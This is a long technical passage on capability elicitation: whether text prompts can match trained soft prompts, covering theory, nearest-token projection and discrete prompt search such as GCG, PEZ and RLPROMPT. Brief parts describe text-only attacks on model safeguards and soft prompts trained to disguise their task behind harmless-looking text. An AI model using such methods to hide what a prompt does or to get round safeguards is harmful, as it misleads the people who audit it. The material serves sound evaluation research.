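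Petrov and colleagues allow an exception to this for vectors that work as a lookup table. They don't think real transformers behave this way, but the word-list experiment by Li, Cotterell and Sachan came close, since a prefix enabled GPT-2 to reproduce thousands of arbitrary labels. An evaluator therefore still needs controls before taking a successful soft prompt as proof of an existing ability.

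The equations also describe only one layer with unchanged input. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes change attention patterns significantly in real language models, and that longer prefixes change them more. This is compatible with the equations, because every layer after the first receives input that the prefix has altered. Petrov and colleagues themselves show that a prefix can change attention in the next layer, though less freely than fine-tuning can.

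The limits in this part of the theory can't prevent a text from achieving the calendar result, because the soft prompt has already achieved it.

### Models that text can program

Some results are more favourable to text. Yu and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Qiu and colleagues that prompting is Turing complete, which means that a suitably constructed transformer can calculate any function a computer can, given the right text prompt. The prompt works like a program that the transformer runs. This does not conflict with the incompleteness result, because the two results make different assumptions about the transformer and the task.

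Tokens can in principle specify a complicated behaviour, but whether the trained model produces it depends on how well it follows them. If users have to write out the whole program, they are supplying the ability themselves.

Bhargava and colleagues studied real models with up to 40 billion weights. Their ten-token prompt search succeeded at least 85% of the time when the target was among a model's 75 most likely next tokens. Four or fewer prompt tokens were enough to elicit some of the least likely tokens in the vocabulary. An output's low probability without a prompt is therefore weak evidence that no text can elicit it.

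The counting argument does not rule out a separate prompt for each target, since there are about $10^{47}$ prompts and only tens of thousands of possible targets. The calendar text has a far more demanding task, because the same text would have to produce several correct tokens in a row for every date.

Bhargava and colleagues also prove a limit on which outputs a single attention layer can reach, and anyone with the weights can calculate it. The layer can't reach an output outside the limit, and may or may not be able to reach one inside it. Their theorem doesn't provide a similar limit for a whole model, though one would be very useful to evaluators.

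### Networks that predict coin flips

Genewein and colleagues come closest to a guarantee that an equivalent text exists. Their coin-flip networks learned from sequences of 100 flips. Each sequence came from a coin whose probability of heads they had drawn at random between 0 and 1. After seeing $h$ heads in $n$ flips, the best possible predictor gives the next flip this probability of heads:

$$\frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

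The two networks were a transformer with a single attention layer and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time. After training on many different coins, both behaved much like the ideal predictor, which infers the kind of coin from the flips.

The first target was the coin that lands heads 20% of the time, for which the best predictor gives heads a probability of 0.2 regardless of earlier flips. Genewein and colleagues tested the 64 text prompts, the six-vector soft prompts, and two intermediate kinds of prefix: blends of the two tokens, such as 70% heads and 30% tails, and arbitrary pairs of numbers in place of the tokens. Neither intermediate kind matched the soft prompts, which had 128 trained numbers at each position. They trained the soft prompts on 50-flip sequences, and the predictions got only slightly worse on sequences of 200.

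The formula shows why six flips aren't enough. Three tails in a row bring the prediction to $1/5 = 0.2$, but if the next flip is heads, it jumps to $2/6 \approx 0.33$, because three flips are weak evidence about a coin. After 1,998 flips with 399 heads, the prediction is also 0.2, but another head moves it only to 0.2004. A long text can therefore do almost exactly what the soft prompt did with six vectors.

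Genewein and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the target is a single task that was part of the training mix, some sufficiently long text makes an ideal predictor nearly optimal for it. The proof doesn't cover real networks, which only approximate the ideal. The network they trained saw sequences of at most 100 flips in training, so it might not match the formula on a prompt of 2,000. The proof is still the best theoretical reason to expect that an ability from training has a text equivalent, and to include long prompts in the search for it.

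The other target was a mixture in which half the sequences came from a coin with a 20% chance of heads and half from a coin with an 80% chance. The best predictor starts out undecided and then quickly settles on one of the two. No prefix achieved this in either network. Soft prompts did best, but even extending them from six vectors to 25 wasn't enough. Fine-tuning all the weights worked, as did LoRA on the transformer.

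Theory explains why text prompts fail. The ideal predictor starts by treating every coin bias as equally likely. After any sequence of flips, its belief about the coin's bias has a single peak, which narrows as the flips accumulate. Matching the target requires a belief with two peaks, at 0.2 and 0.8, which no sequence of flips can produce. Two peaks would be possible if, for example, the training had contained only those two coins. The proof doesn't apply to soft prompts, because their vectors aren't flips, so their failure is an experimental finding.

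Wider training could remove the obstacle. Genewein and colleagues show that if an ideal predictor covers every computable pattern, text could make it approximate any computable target. The text might have to be extremely long, though, and they leave open whether a short one would be enough. Nobody can list everything in a large language model's training data, so it is also hard to say which tasks are new to the model.

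They also trained prefixes for networks with random weights. With soft prompts, the untrained transformer's predictions came close to the best possible, both for the two-coin mixture and for coins drawn at random. No other kind of prefix worked. The predictions quickly got worse after the 50 flips used in training. On the untrained LSTM, soft prompts had very little effect.

So a soft prompt can outperform text by exploiting how a network processes unusual vectors, even when the network has learned nothing. Plots of the trained networks' internal values also showed that soft prompts produced states unlike those produced by real flips. If the calendar soft prompt works only on inputs about as long as its training examples, the evaluator should suspect that it exploits the network in a similar way.

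### The same state and the same behaviour

Even if soft prompts put a model into states that text never produces, text might still produce the same behaviour. The most explicit theorem about such states concerns activation steering, in which someone adds a vector to the model's internal values at one layer, at every token position. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that a steered internal state almost surely matches no state that a text prompt can produce.

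Only finitely many prompts fit within the length limit, so text can reach only finitely many points in the continuous space of internal states. The proof that a steered state misses all of these points starts with one steered prompt and one candidate text. Let $g(\theta)$ be the squared distance between the internal states they produce when the model has weights $\theta$. An exact match means $g(\theta) = 0$.

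If the model uses smooth activation functions, $g$ is an analytic function, one that equals its Taylor series around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Mishra and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one set of weights for which $g$ is greater than zero. Weights drawn at random therefore have zero probability of giving an exact match with that text, and the probability of an exact match with any possible text is also zero. To extend this to trained models, they rely on a 2025 result by Nikolaou and colleagues, who showed that ordinary training preserves a closely related property.

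The theorem covers both random steering vectors and the usual kind, which researchers compute by subtracting the model's average state on one set of prompts from its average state on another. Someone could design a vector that forces a match at one position, but the states would almost surely differ again at the next token. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers, and it doesn't cover near matches.

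Mishra and colleagues then tried to reproduce steered states with text on small versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, none with much more than a billion weights. They used two steering vectors that changed how the models answered, and ten prompts for each. They mainly used SipIt, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from internal states by trying every vocabulary token at each position. SipIt recovered the original prompts from unsteered states, but with steered states it failed at the first token for every model and prompt. When they took the closest tokens instead, these mostly spelled out the original prompt, which produced the unsteered answer.

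They also tried much longer prompts. On Llama, the longest ones often made the model behave much as it did when steered, but its internal states moved further from the steered states as the prompts grew. In another test, they showed Llama the steered model's answer and told it to copy that answer. It did so word for word, but its internal states still didn't match the steered ones.

The copying test is a direct counterexample to the inference that different internal states must produce different behaviour. The output was identical although the states differed, so a text needn't reproduce a state to reproduce what the model writes. Copying doesn't show any ability, though, because the prompt already contained the answer.

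A text can lead to the right answer without reproducing a soft prompt's exact internal state, as long as it comes close enough. The model's output depends on which token gets the highest score, and a small change in the internal values usually leaves the same token on top, much as 2.7 and 3 round to the same whole number.

Nikolaou and colleagues showed that two different prompts almost surely never produce the same state. "What is the capital of France?" and "Name the capital of France" therefore put the model into different states, but both get the answer "Paris", so different states can still produce the same behaviour.

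For a given question, let $T$ be the set of states that text prompts can produce, and $B$ the set of states that lead to the correct answer. Mishra and colleagues prove that a particular steered state $s$ is not in $T$, but showing that no text produces the correct answer would require proving that $T$ and $B$ have no states in common. For a whole task, it would be enough to prove that no single prompt produces, for every question, a state in that question's $B$. Either proof would require knowing where the states in $T$ lie, which the theorem does not establish.

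Mishra and colleagues sometimes overstate their conclusion, as when they write that no real prompt exhibits the steered behaviour. Elsewhere they accept that text may achieve a similar result by other means. In one test of safeguards, a text-only method worked almost as often as steering on most of the seven models, but one specially trained model resisted the text-only method but not steering. So they are right to advise evaluators to measure and report what text can do separately from what white-box access can do.

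They also say that their claim doesn't extend to soft prompts. A similar proof might work for soft prompts, because trained vectors almost never equal token embeddings. But like the original proof, it would only be about internal states, and wouldn't rule out a text that produces the same behaviour. They tried and failed to imitate steering with up to 15 trained prefix vectors, but this doesn't prove that no such prefix exists.

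### What theory can establish about the calendar ability

The coin-flip results give the evaluator some reason to expect that an equivalent text exists. If the training data included many passages that convert dates correctly, a long enough prompt in the style of those passages should make correct conversion the most likely continuation. This reason is stronger the more closely the model resembles an ideal predictor, but nobody can measure that resemblance for date conversion without trying prompts. It is also stronger if the soft prompt needed only a few vectors and works on centuries it wasn't trained on, because the text would then probably have to specify little.

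The counting argument is a reason to expect that a short text can't match the full 80%. Some of the soft prompt's gain may come from arbitrary details of the training answers, and a short text can specify few of them. If a text reaches 70% and the remaining errors are all about such details, the text has probably brought out the whole ability.

None of this establishes a prompt length at which an equivalent text must exist, or one at which the evaluator can stop searching. Until someone finds such a text, the evaluator should report that it is unknown whether one exists, and list the prompt lengths and search methods tried.

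## Replacing each vector with its nearest token

The fastest way to look for a text that elicits the same ability as a trained soft prompt is nearest-token projection, which replaces each vector of the soft prompt with the token whose embedding is closest. A computer can make the million comparisons needed for 20 vectors and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens in a fraction of a second, but the resulting text usually performs badly.

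### Three meanings of "closest"

Let $p_l$ be the vector at position $l$ of the soft prompt, and $e_v$ the embedding of token $v$. The projection picks a token for each position separately:

$$\hat{v}_l = \arg\min_{v} \lVert p_l - e_v \rVert$$

*Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning* (2022) uses this version, which measures straight-line (Euclidean) distance. Khashabi and colleagues instead pick the token with the largest dot product, $p_l \cdot e_v$. A third option is cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors and so compares only their directions.

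The three measures can give different nearest tokens. For the vector $(4, 0)$ and the tokens below, the nearest token is C by dot product, A by cosine and B by distance.

| Token | Dot product | Cosine | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at (1, 0) | 4 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| B at (4, 2) | 16 | 0.89 | 2.0 |
| C at (6, 6) | 24 | 0.71 | 6.3 |

They disagree because the token embeddings have different lengths. Squaring the distance gives

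$$\lVert p - e \rVert^2 = \lVert p \rVert^2 - 2\,p \cdot e + \lVert e \rVert^2$$

and since $\lVert p \rVert^2$ is the same for every token, the closest token is the one with the largest $p \cdot e - \lVert e \rVert^2/2$. So Euclidean distance penalises long tokens, while the dot product tends to favour them. If all tokens had the same length, the three measures would always agree.

In real models, token embeddings differ in length. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) measured the input embeddings of several older models. GPT-2's have an average length of 3.96 with a standard deviation of 0.44, and T5-large's average 457 with a standard deviation of 64. The measures of nearness will therefore sometimes pick different tokens, so an evaluator should report which one they used.

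Projection by dot product can also fail to map a token's embedding back to that token. Token A's dot product is 1 with itself but 6 with token C, so projecting A's embedding returns C. A quick test of any projection is to feed it the embeddings of an ordinary sentence and check whether it returns the same sentence.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a model has only two tokens, "day" at $(1, 0)$ and "month" at $(-1, 0)$. It answers "yes" if the second coordinate of its input is positive and "no" if negative. The soft prompts $(1, 0.4)$ and $(1, -0.4)$ then produce opposite answers, but "day" is the nearest token to both, whichever measure the evaluator uses. Replacing either prompt with "day" discards its second coordinate, the only one that affects the answer.

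Now add a third token, "year", at $(-1, 0.5)$. A user can get a "yes" by typing "year", but the projection misses this text equivalent. The soft prompt $(1, 0.4)$ is 0.4 away from "day" and about 2.0 away from "year", so it still projects to "day".

### Why so many soft prompts share one projection

Khashabi and colleagues prove that infinitely many vectors project to each token. If $D$ is the distance from a token to its nearest neighbour in the vocabulary, any vector less than $D/2$ from the token is closer to it than to any other token, and there are infinitely many such vectors. The same holds at every position, so infinitely many soft prompts project to each text.

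The proof works for any true distance measure. The dot product isn't one, but doubling a vector doubles its dot product with every token, so the same token still has the highest. Any token that has the highest dot product with one vector therefore has the highest with infinitely many.

Rounding doesn't help much. At 16 bits per number, an average 20-token text still has around $10^{394{,}000}$ soft prompts that project to it.

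Those soft prompts might still all behave roughly like the text they surround. Khashabi and colleagues suspected that they do different things, because the network's many layers can turn a small difference in the input vectors into a large difference in the output.

### Soft prompts that read as something else

To test this, they tried to train soft prompts that solved one task while projecting to a text about something else. They used GPT-2 Large, with 774 million weights, five classification tasks, and 62 unrelated target texts. Of these texts, 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from the Pile.

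Each soft prompt started as the embeddings of its target text, $P_{\text{text}}$. Training then minimised the usual loss plus a penalty for moving away from that text:

$$\ell'(P) = \ell(P) + \gamma\,\frac{\lVert P - P_{\text{text}} \rVert^2}{L}$$

Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives ordinary training. A very large $\gamma$ would hold the vectors at the target text, where they would do the task badly. The researchers found that $\gamma = 0.01$ was a reasonable compromise for all five tasks. For comparison, they trained soft prompts of the same length from the same starting points without the penalty. The results below are averages over the 62 texts, with three training runs for each.

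| Task | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Relative loss | Word overlap with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two ratings | 92.4% | 91.9% | 0.6% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five ratings | 50.3% | 49.3% | 2.0% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.8% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 90.5% | 89.2% | 1.5% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer a question wants (TREC) | 88.0% | 86.0% | 2.3% | 86.1% |

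On the first four tasks, the soft prompts projected to over 94% of the chosen words and lost 1.2% of their accuracy on average. On TREC the overlap was only 86%, perhaps because effective prompts for TREC are hard to learn in the first place, as Khashabi and colleagues suggest.

One soft prompt sorted film reviews into five ratings with 50.5% accuracy, about the average for soft prompts without the penalty. Replacing each of its vectors with the nearest token gave exactly the intended text, a line of C++ code that keeps a number within a range. When a projection differed from the intended text by a word or two, the stray word was sometimes relevant to the task. "Terrible" appeared in the middle of the code in another soft prompt for film reviews, and "Category" in one for news topics. But "Messi" and "GoPro" also appeared, so an evaluator who didn't already know the task would have trouble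 telling which words were related to it.

A projection that correctly describes the task isn't much better evidence. Khashabi and colleagues wrote five accurate descriptions of each task and trained soft prompts to project to them. These prompts lost 1.6% of their accuracy on average, compared with 1.4% for prompts trained to project to the irrelevant texts. If the projected words had much to do with how the vectors work, the prompts that projected to accurate descriptions should have lost less accuracy.

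The effect was weaker for very short prompts. The overlap was below 60% with four-token targets and nearly complete with 14 or more tokens. The effect was stronger in larger models. On two-way classification of film reviews, the relative loss fell from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest, which has 1.5 billion weights.

These soft prompts were deliberately trained to stay near an irrelevant text. They show that a projection can misrepresent the task, which matters if someone else supplied the soft prompt and might want it to look harmless. The experiment doesn't show whether projections are also misleading for soft prompts trained without that goal. Khashabi and colleagues also didn't run the projected texts as prompts, so they didn't measure how much performance the conversion loses.

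### Projections after ordinary training

*Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (2023) tested the nearest tokens as prompts, using the trained vectors that Zhong, Friedman and Chen had developed for recalling facts from BERT. The soft prompts got 48.3% of the facts right, and their nearest tokens got 1.2%. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), a prompt meant to make a model answer in German produced no German replies after its vectors were replaced with their nearest tokens.

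In the BERT experiments, the projection also depended heavily on where training started. When the vectors started as real tokens, either random ones or a handwritten prompt, they always projected back to exactly those tokens. When they started as random numbers, they had the same nearest tokens for several different kinds of fact. The projection revealed little about the task in either case.

This can make a projection look better than it is. Suppose the evaluator initializes the calendar soft prompt with the best handwritten prompt, which scores 35%. If the trained vectors project back to that prompt, the projected text also scores 35%, but the evaluator already had this text before training.

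### How far soft prompts lie from real tokens

Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023), in *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature*, found that soft prompts lie in different regions of the embedding space from natural language, and they warn that comparing the two directly may be misleading. Even the nearest token to a vector can be far from it. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) suggests that because a model sees only token embeddings during training, its behaviour in the space between them may be jagged, so moving a vector to the nearest token could change the output unpredictably.

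Measurements on newer models partly agree with this. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* examined 256-vector soft prompts for six models, with each vector starting as a randomly chosen token. After training, 84–100% of the vectors in each model were still nearest to their starting token. But in five of the six models, the vectors had moved far from their starting tokens, with a median cosine similarity of 0.25–0.34. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports the same pattern for a single trained vector that started as the word "thing". In Qwen and Gemma models, the vector ended up far from "thing", but "thing" was still its nearest token.

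In a space with thousands of dimensions, a vector can easily move this far from its starting token and still be closer to it than to any other token. Suppose a vector starts at a token's embedding and moves three times that embedding's length in a random direction. The move is almost at right angles to the embedding, so the cosine similarity between the vector and the embedding falls to about $1/\sqrt{1 + 3^2} \approx 0.32$. But with 4,096 dimensions, the vector typically moves only $3/\sqrt{4{,}096} \approx 0.05$ embedding lengths along the direction of any other given token, so the starting token is still the nearest. Training doesn't move vectors at random, but the measured values are similar, which suggests that the nearest token mostly reflects where training began.

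A cosine of 0.3 can also mean different things in different models. Luisto found that the average cosine similarity between two tokens is 0.27 in GPT-2, 0.06 in T5-small and 0.44 in one version of BERT. So in GPT-2, a vector with a cosine of 0.3 to its nearest token would be hardly more similar to that token than a random token is. An evaluator should calculate the average for their own model before deciding whether a vector is close to language.

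For the sixth model, a version of GPT-OSS, the soft prompt's vectors barely changed direction from their starting tokens (cosine 0.999), although they may have changed in length. This doesn't fit the idea that soft prompts lie far from language. The prompt is the maths one described earlier, which closed 86.8% of the gap to the model with extra reinforcement learning, measured by how closely next-token predictions matched. Its random starting tokens closed 2%. Replacing each vector with its nearest token must give nearly the same text as those starting tokens, so the replacement can lose nearly all of the gain even when the vectors point in almost the same direction as real tokens.

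### A case where the nearest tokens helped

*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* provides the main evidence for projection. The researchers trained soft prompts of one to three vectors to help a model that reads images and text find objects in unusual pictures, such as aerial photographs and images of defects in wood. Each vector started as the embedding of a space character. After training, the researchers replaced each vector with its nearest text token by cosine similarity and tested the model again.

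The results below are average precision scores, on a scale from 0 to 100. They leave out a ninth dataset, on which every version scored zero.

| Dataset | Vectors | No soft prompt | Soft prompt | Nearest tokens | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial photographs | 1 | 4.4 | 11.4 | 6.9 | 36% |
| Document elements | 1 | 10.6 | 14.4 | 11.1 | 13% |
| Industrial defects | 1 | 4.9 | 8.0 | 5.8 | 29% |
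| FLIR camera images | 2 | 9.3 | 16.6 | 11.3 | 27% |
| Lacrosse | 2 | 14.2 | 24.0 | 17.6 | 35% |
| Wood defects | 2 | 5.9 | 11.0 | 8.7 | 55% |
| Plants and animals | 2 | 27.6 | 28.8 | 25.1 | below 0 |
| Sports actions | 3 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 2.6 | below 0 |

The nearest tokens beat the baseline on six of the eight datasets, where they kept about a third of the soft prompts' total gain. Over all eight, they kept about 24%. According to the study's main text, substitution retains most of the adaptation, but its figures don't support this. Still, a third is far more than the BERT projections kept.

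The researchers treat differences below about one point as ties, which leaves four clear improvements. Repeating the test with the same vectors changed the scores very little, but retraining the vectors changed the scores a lot. The lacrosse soft prompt scored 24.1 in one training run and 11.0 and 13.2 in two others, both below the baseline of 14.2. The nearest tokens might do much worse after another training run.

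It's also unclear whether training found useful tokens or whether an extra space in the prompt happens to help. The researchers mention that the nearest text token was usually the space that the vector started from. If so, many of the "projected prompts" were just one or two extra spaces between the image and the question, which the baseline didn't have. Running the model with untrained spaces in the same positions would distinguish between the two explanations.

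Projection was no use in a smaller experiment from the same study. The researchers trained four soft prompts of ten vectors each, two for adding numbers and two for multiplying them. The prompts gave the right answer 86–100% of the time. All 40 vectors had the same nearest token, a rare musical symbol, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, so the addition and multiplication prompts had identical projections, much like the two soft prompts that both project to "day".

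The object-detection prompts differ from the failures in several ways:

- **Starting point.** They began as a space, which hardly changes what a prompt means. The GPT-OSS prompt began as 256 random tokens, so projecting it returns a long string of nonsense. A harmless start limits the damage when the projection simply returns to it.
- **Number of vectors.** Replacing one vector introduces one error, while replacing 256 introduces 256, and they may add up. Khashabi and colleagues also had more trouble making very short prompts project to an arbitrary text. But within the object-detection results, the one-vector prompts didn't clearly keep more of their gain than the two-vector ones.
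- **Distance moved.** One would expect vectors that stay near real tokens to survive replacement better. The GPT-OSS and arithmetic prompts show that this isn't enough, because the direction of the move matters too. In the two-dimensional example, a vector can move a long way along the first coordinate without changing the answer, but a move of 0.4 along the second removes it.

The experiments differ in all three respects at once, as well as in model and task, so they can't show which one matters most.

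### What the evaluator can conclude

A failed projection is no evidence that text can't elicit the ability. Suppose the 20 calendar vectors project to a jumble of words that scores 21%, against 20% with no prompt. The evaluator has tested only one text, chosen by a measure that often reflects the vectors' starting point more than the task. Trying other starting points or distance measures gives a few more candidates, but their failure would add little evidence.

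Readable nearest tokens don't explain the ability until someone has run them as a prompt. For example, finding "Julian" and "add" in the projection doesn't by itself show that the vectors encode an instruction to apply the conversion rule. The evaluator should type the projected words as a prompt, test them on new dates, and compare the score with the scores for the starting text and for no prompt.

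If the projected text scores 50%, the evaluator has found a text that brings out half of the soft prompt's gain. This result holds even if the method that produced the text is unreliable. But it doesn't prove that the vectors work the same way as the words, because a soft prompt can project to an accurate description of its task without depending on that description.

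## Searching for a text prompt directly

The evaluator needs tokens that have the same effect on the model as the trained vectors, but nearest-token projection looks only for tokens that resemble those vectors. A direct search therefore runs candidate texts on the task's examples and keeps those that lower the loss. The $10^{94}$ possible twenty-token prompts are too many to try, and because the problem is NP-complete, no known efficient method solves every case. Practical methods instead use information from the model to choose candidates, and any of them can miss a text that works.

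### Swapping one token at a time

One clue is the gradient. A text can't move a small distance the way a soft prompt can, but the gradient also gives a rough estimate of what a whole swap would do. If position $i$ holds token $a_i$, replacing it with token $v$ changes the loss by about

$$\Delta_{i,v} \approx (e_v - e_{a_i}) \cdot \nabla_{e_{a_i}} \ell$$

One backward pass gives the gradient at every position in the prompt. For a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is enough to estimate how each of about a million single-token substitutions would change the loss. *AutoPrompt* (2020) used this method to search for prompts, then used the prompts to test BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, on factual recall, sentiment and logical inference.

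The estimates are accurate only if the loss keeps changing at the same rate all the way to the new token, which is rarely true over such a distance. Suppose embeddings have a single coordinate $x$, the loss is $(x-1)^2$, and the current token is at 0, where the slope is $-2$. For a token at 1, the estimated change is $-2$ and the true change is $-1$. For a token at 5, the estimated change is $-10$, a drop five times as large, but the loss rises from 1 to 16. So the search should use the estimates only to shortlist swaps, and then run the model on those swaps.

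A common version is greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG. *ADAPT* (2026), which looks for texts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside a model, describes it in these steps:

1. Start from any text and compute the gradient at each position.
2. For each position, list the $k$ tokens with the best estimates.
3. Make $B$ candidate texts, each with one random position changed to a random token from that position's list.
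4. Run the model on all the candidates, keep the one with the lowest loss, and repeat.

Searching for a text prompt directly takes training examples, white-box access to the model and a lot of computing. A search with 250 steps and 512 candidates per step has to run the model on 128,000 candidate prompts.

The search typically fails by getting stuck in a local optimum, a text that no single-token swap improves although a better text exists. Suppose a calendar prompt works only if it names both calendars, and naming just one doesn't help. Then no single swap lowers the loss. Changing two tokens at once would solve this, but a 20-token prompt has about $5 \times 10^{11}$ possible double swaps, compared with a million single ones.

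### Projecting at every training step

Another family of methods moves vectors by gradient descent, as in soft-prompt training, but keeps returning them to real tokens. The simplest version projects each vector to its nearest token after every step, but this often stalls. For example, suppose the token "day" is at 1, "month" is at $-1$, and each gradient step moves the vector 0.3 to the left. A vector that starts at 1 moves to 0.7, is projected back to 1, and repeats this forever. A much larger step would cross the midpoint, but might also jump past good tokens.

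Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, proposed a fix called PEZ. It keeps a continuous copy of the prompt, $P$, which it never resets. At each step it projects $P$ to real tokens, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the continuous copy:

```
P ← embeddings of L randomly chosen tokens
repeat T times:
    take a batch of examples X with answers Y
    P′ ← P with each row replaced by its nearest token embedding
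    g ← gradient of the loss on (X, Y) at P′
    P ← P − η·g
return the tokens nearest to the rows of P
```

Small moves now add up instead of disappearing. In the example, $P$ moves from 1 to 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 and $-0.2$, and the projection changes from "day" to "month" after the fourth step.

PEZ needs the same access as token swapping but only one forward and one backward pass per step. But it changes tokens without first checking that the change helps. The gradient describes the loss near the old tokens, so the new token may be much worse. The evaluator should therefore score the projected text regularly and keep the best version rather than the last.

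On GPT-2 Large, PEZ sorted news articles by topic with 77.1% accuracy, compared with 74.4% and 74.6% for two methods that reset the vectors after every step. On film reviews, the three methods performed about the same (88.1% for PEZ, 87.6% and 88.3% for the others). Soft prompts reached 92.8% on news and 93.4% on reviews, so stalling explains only a small part of the gap between these methods and soft prompts.

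Wen and colleagues also added a small penalty for unnatural text. The penalty hardly changed the accuracy and didn't make the prompts readable. One film-review prompt from this version began "negative vibeThis immatureollywood".

### Training a distribution over tokens

Instead of committing to a token at each step, a search can give every token a probability at every position and train the probabilities. Let $\phi_{l,v}$ be a trainable score for token $v$ at position $l$. The model receives a weighted average of all the token embeddings:

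$$w_{l,v} = \frac{\exp(\phi_{l,v}/\tau)}{\sum_u \exp(\phi_{l,u}/\tau)}, \qquad p_l = \sum_v w_{l,v}\, e_v$$

Since $p_l$ changes smoothly with the scores, ordinary gradient descent works. The temperature $\tau$ controls how concentrated the weights are. If the only two tokens are "day" with a score of 1 and "month" with a score of 0.5, their weights are 62% and 38% at $\tau = 1$, but 99.3% and 0.7% at $\tau = 0.1$. The trainer lowers $\tau$ during training, then takes the token with the most weight at each position. A variant called Gumbel-softmax adds random noise to the scores so that training tries different tokens. *RainbowPrompt* (2025) uses it to decide which layers of a model should receive trained prompts.

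Training may find a good average of tokens rather than a good token. With equal weights on "day" at $(1, 0)$ and "month" at $(-1, 0)$, the model receives $(0, 0)$, which is neither token's embedding. If the model does well with that input, the loss falls, then rises again as the weights sharpen. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows so many averages that early training is close to ordinary soft-prompt training.

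Rounding may reduce performance only slightly when there are few options. *PEML* (2026) used these methods to choose a design for trained prompts and measured how much performance dropped when it replaced the weighted mixture with a single choice. The drop was 0.7 points with plain softmax, 0.6 with Gumbel-softmax, and 1.1 with the straight-through estimator, which uses the rounded choice in the forward pass and ignores the rounding when computing gradients. Choosing 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 is a much larger problem, so these figures provide little evidence about the loss an evaluator should expect.

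### Penalties that keep vectors near tokens

A gentler approach trains a soft prompt with an extra cost for distance from the vocabulary:

$$\ell(P) + \gamma \sum_{l} \min_v \lVert p_l - e_v \rVert^2$$

If the vectors end up very close to real tokens, the final projection should change them little. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* uses penalties to pull vectors towards readable tokens and cites earlier work that pulled them towards handwritten prompts.

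$\gamma$ is hard to choose. If it is too small, the vectors can still carry information that the projection deletes, and if it is too large, they never move away from their starting tokens. Even with an intermediate value, a low penalised loss doesn't show that the rounded text works, since the penalised vectors that Khashabi and colleagues trained solved one task while staying close to the words of a prompt for another. PEZ avoids this problem because it measures the loss on real tokens throughout.

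### Reinforcement learning

The methods described so far all need gradients from the model under test. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *RLPROMPT*, avoided this by training a second, small model to write the prompts. They took a frozen copy of distilGPT-2, which has 82 million weights, and inserted a small trainable network. The resulting "policy" wrote a prompt one token at a time. The researchers ran the prompt on the target model, turned the result into a reward, and adjusted the policy to make high-scoring prompts more likely.

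The search needs only scores from the target model, not its weights. But for classification, Deng and colleagues based the reward on the probabilities of the possible answers. Some services return only text, so their users would have to base the reward on whether each reply is correct, which gives a coarser signal. *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Engineering* (2025) lists another gradient-free option, which tries small changes around the current prompt and uses the scores to estimate which direction helps.

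Reinforcement learning typically fails because the rewards are noisy. Some inputs are easier than others, so a prompt can look good because it was tested on easy ones. Deng and colleagues corrected for this by comparing prompts on the same input, and without the correction, training collapsed easily. The policy can also exploit a poorly designed reward, for example by finding a prompt that makes the model give one class a very high probability whatever the input, so they added a large bonus for correct answers.

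On seven classification tasks, with RoBERTa-large and 16 training examples per class, the method's five-token text prompts averaged 75.8% accuracy, compared with 69.2% for soft prompts. Handwritten prompts averaged 68.6%, and AutoPrompt averaged only 56.7% even though it used gradients.

In theory, the best soft prompt fits the training examples at least as well as any text of the same length, but training may not find it. With so few examples, soft-prompt training was erratic, and accuracy on one set of film reviews had a standard deviation of 14.6 points across runs. Five tokens of text also have little room to memorise the training examples. If text outperforms a soft prompt, an evaluator should first try training the soft prompt better, because a weak one is a poor basis for comparison.

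The winning prompts were mostly gibberish, such as "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". In a task that rewrites sentences in a different style, requiring fluent prompts lowered the score for preserving content from 72.1 to 52.4. A search restricted to readable text may therefore miss much of what text prompts can elicit, though gibberish is harder for a text-only user to come up with.

### Token sequences that change when typed

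All these methods can return a sequence of tokens that nobody can type. The tokenizer splits a given string in one standard way, and the search may have found a different split. For example, it might return the two tokens "prob" and "able", which together read "probable". When a user types that word, the tokenizer may produce the single token "probable", so the model receives a different input from the one the evaluator tested.

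Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, state the condition that a searched prompt $a$ should meet:

$$\text{tok}(\text{dec}(a)) = a$$

The function dec turns tokens into text, and tok turns text into tokens. At each stage, the search discards every candidate token sequence that changes when dec and then tok are applied to it. This is better than checking only the final prompt, because by then the search may have built the prompt around a sequence that doesn't survive the conversion.

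Searched prompts are especially likely to fail the test because they tend to contain word fragments and odd characters, as *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) notes. Tokens can also change where the prompt meets the question. *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (2026) compared tokenizing two adjoining pieces of text separately and together, using maths solutions in which a calculator's result follows the model's own text. The tokens changed at 19 of 8,564 joins, because an equals sign at the end of one piece merged with a point or minus sign at the start of the next. Such changes were rare, but a fixed prompt ending in a character that merges easily could be affected on many questions. The evaluator should therefore run the test on the prompt and question together.

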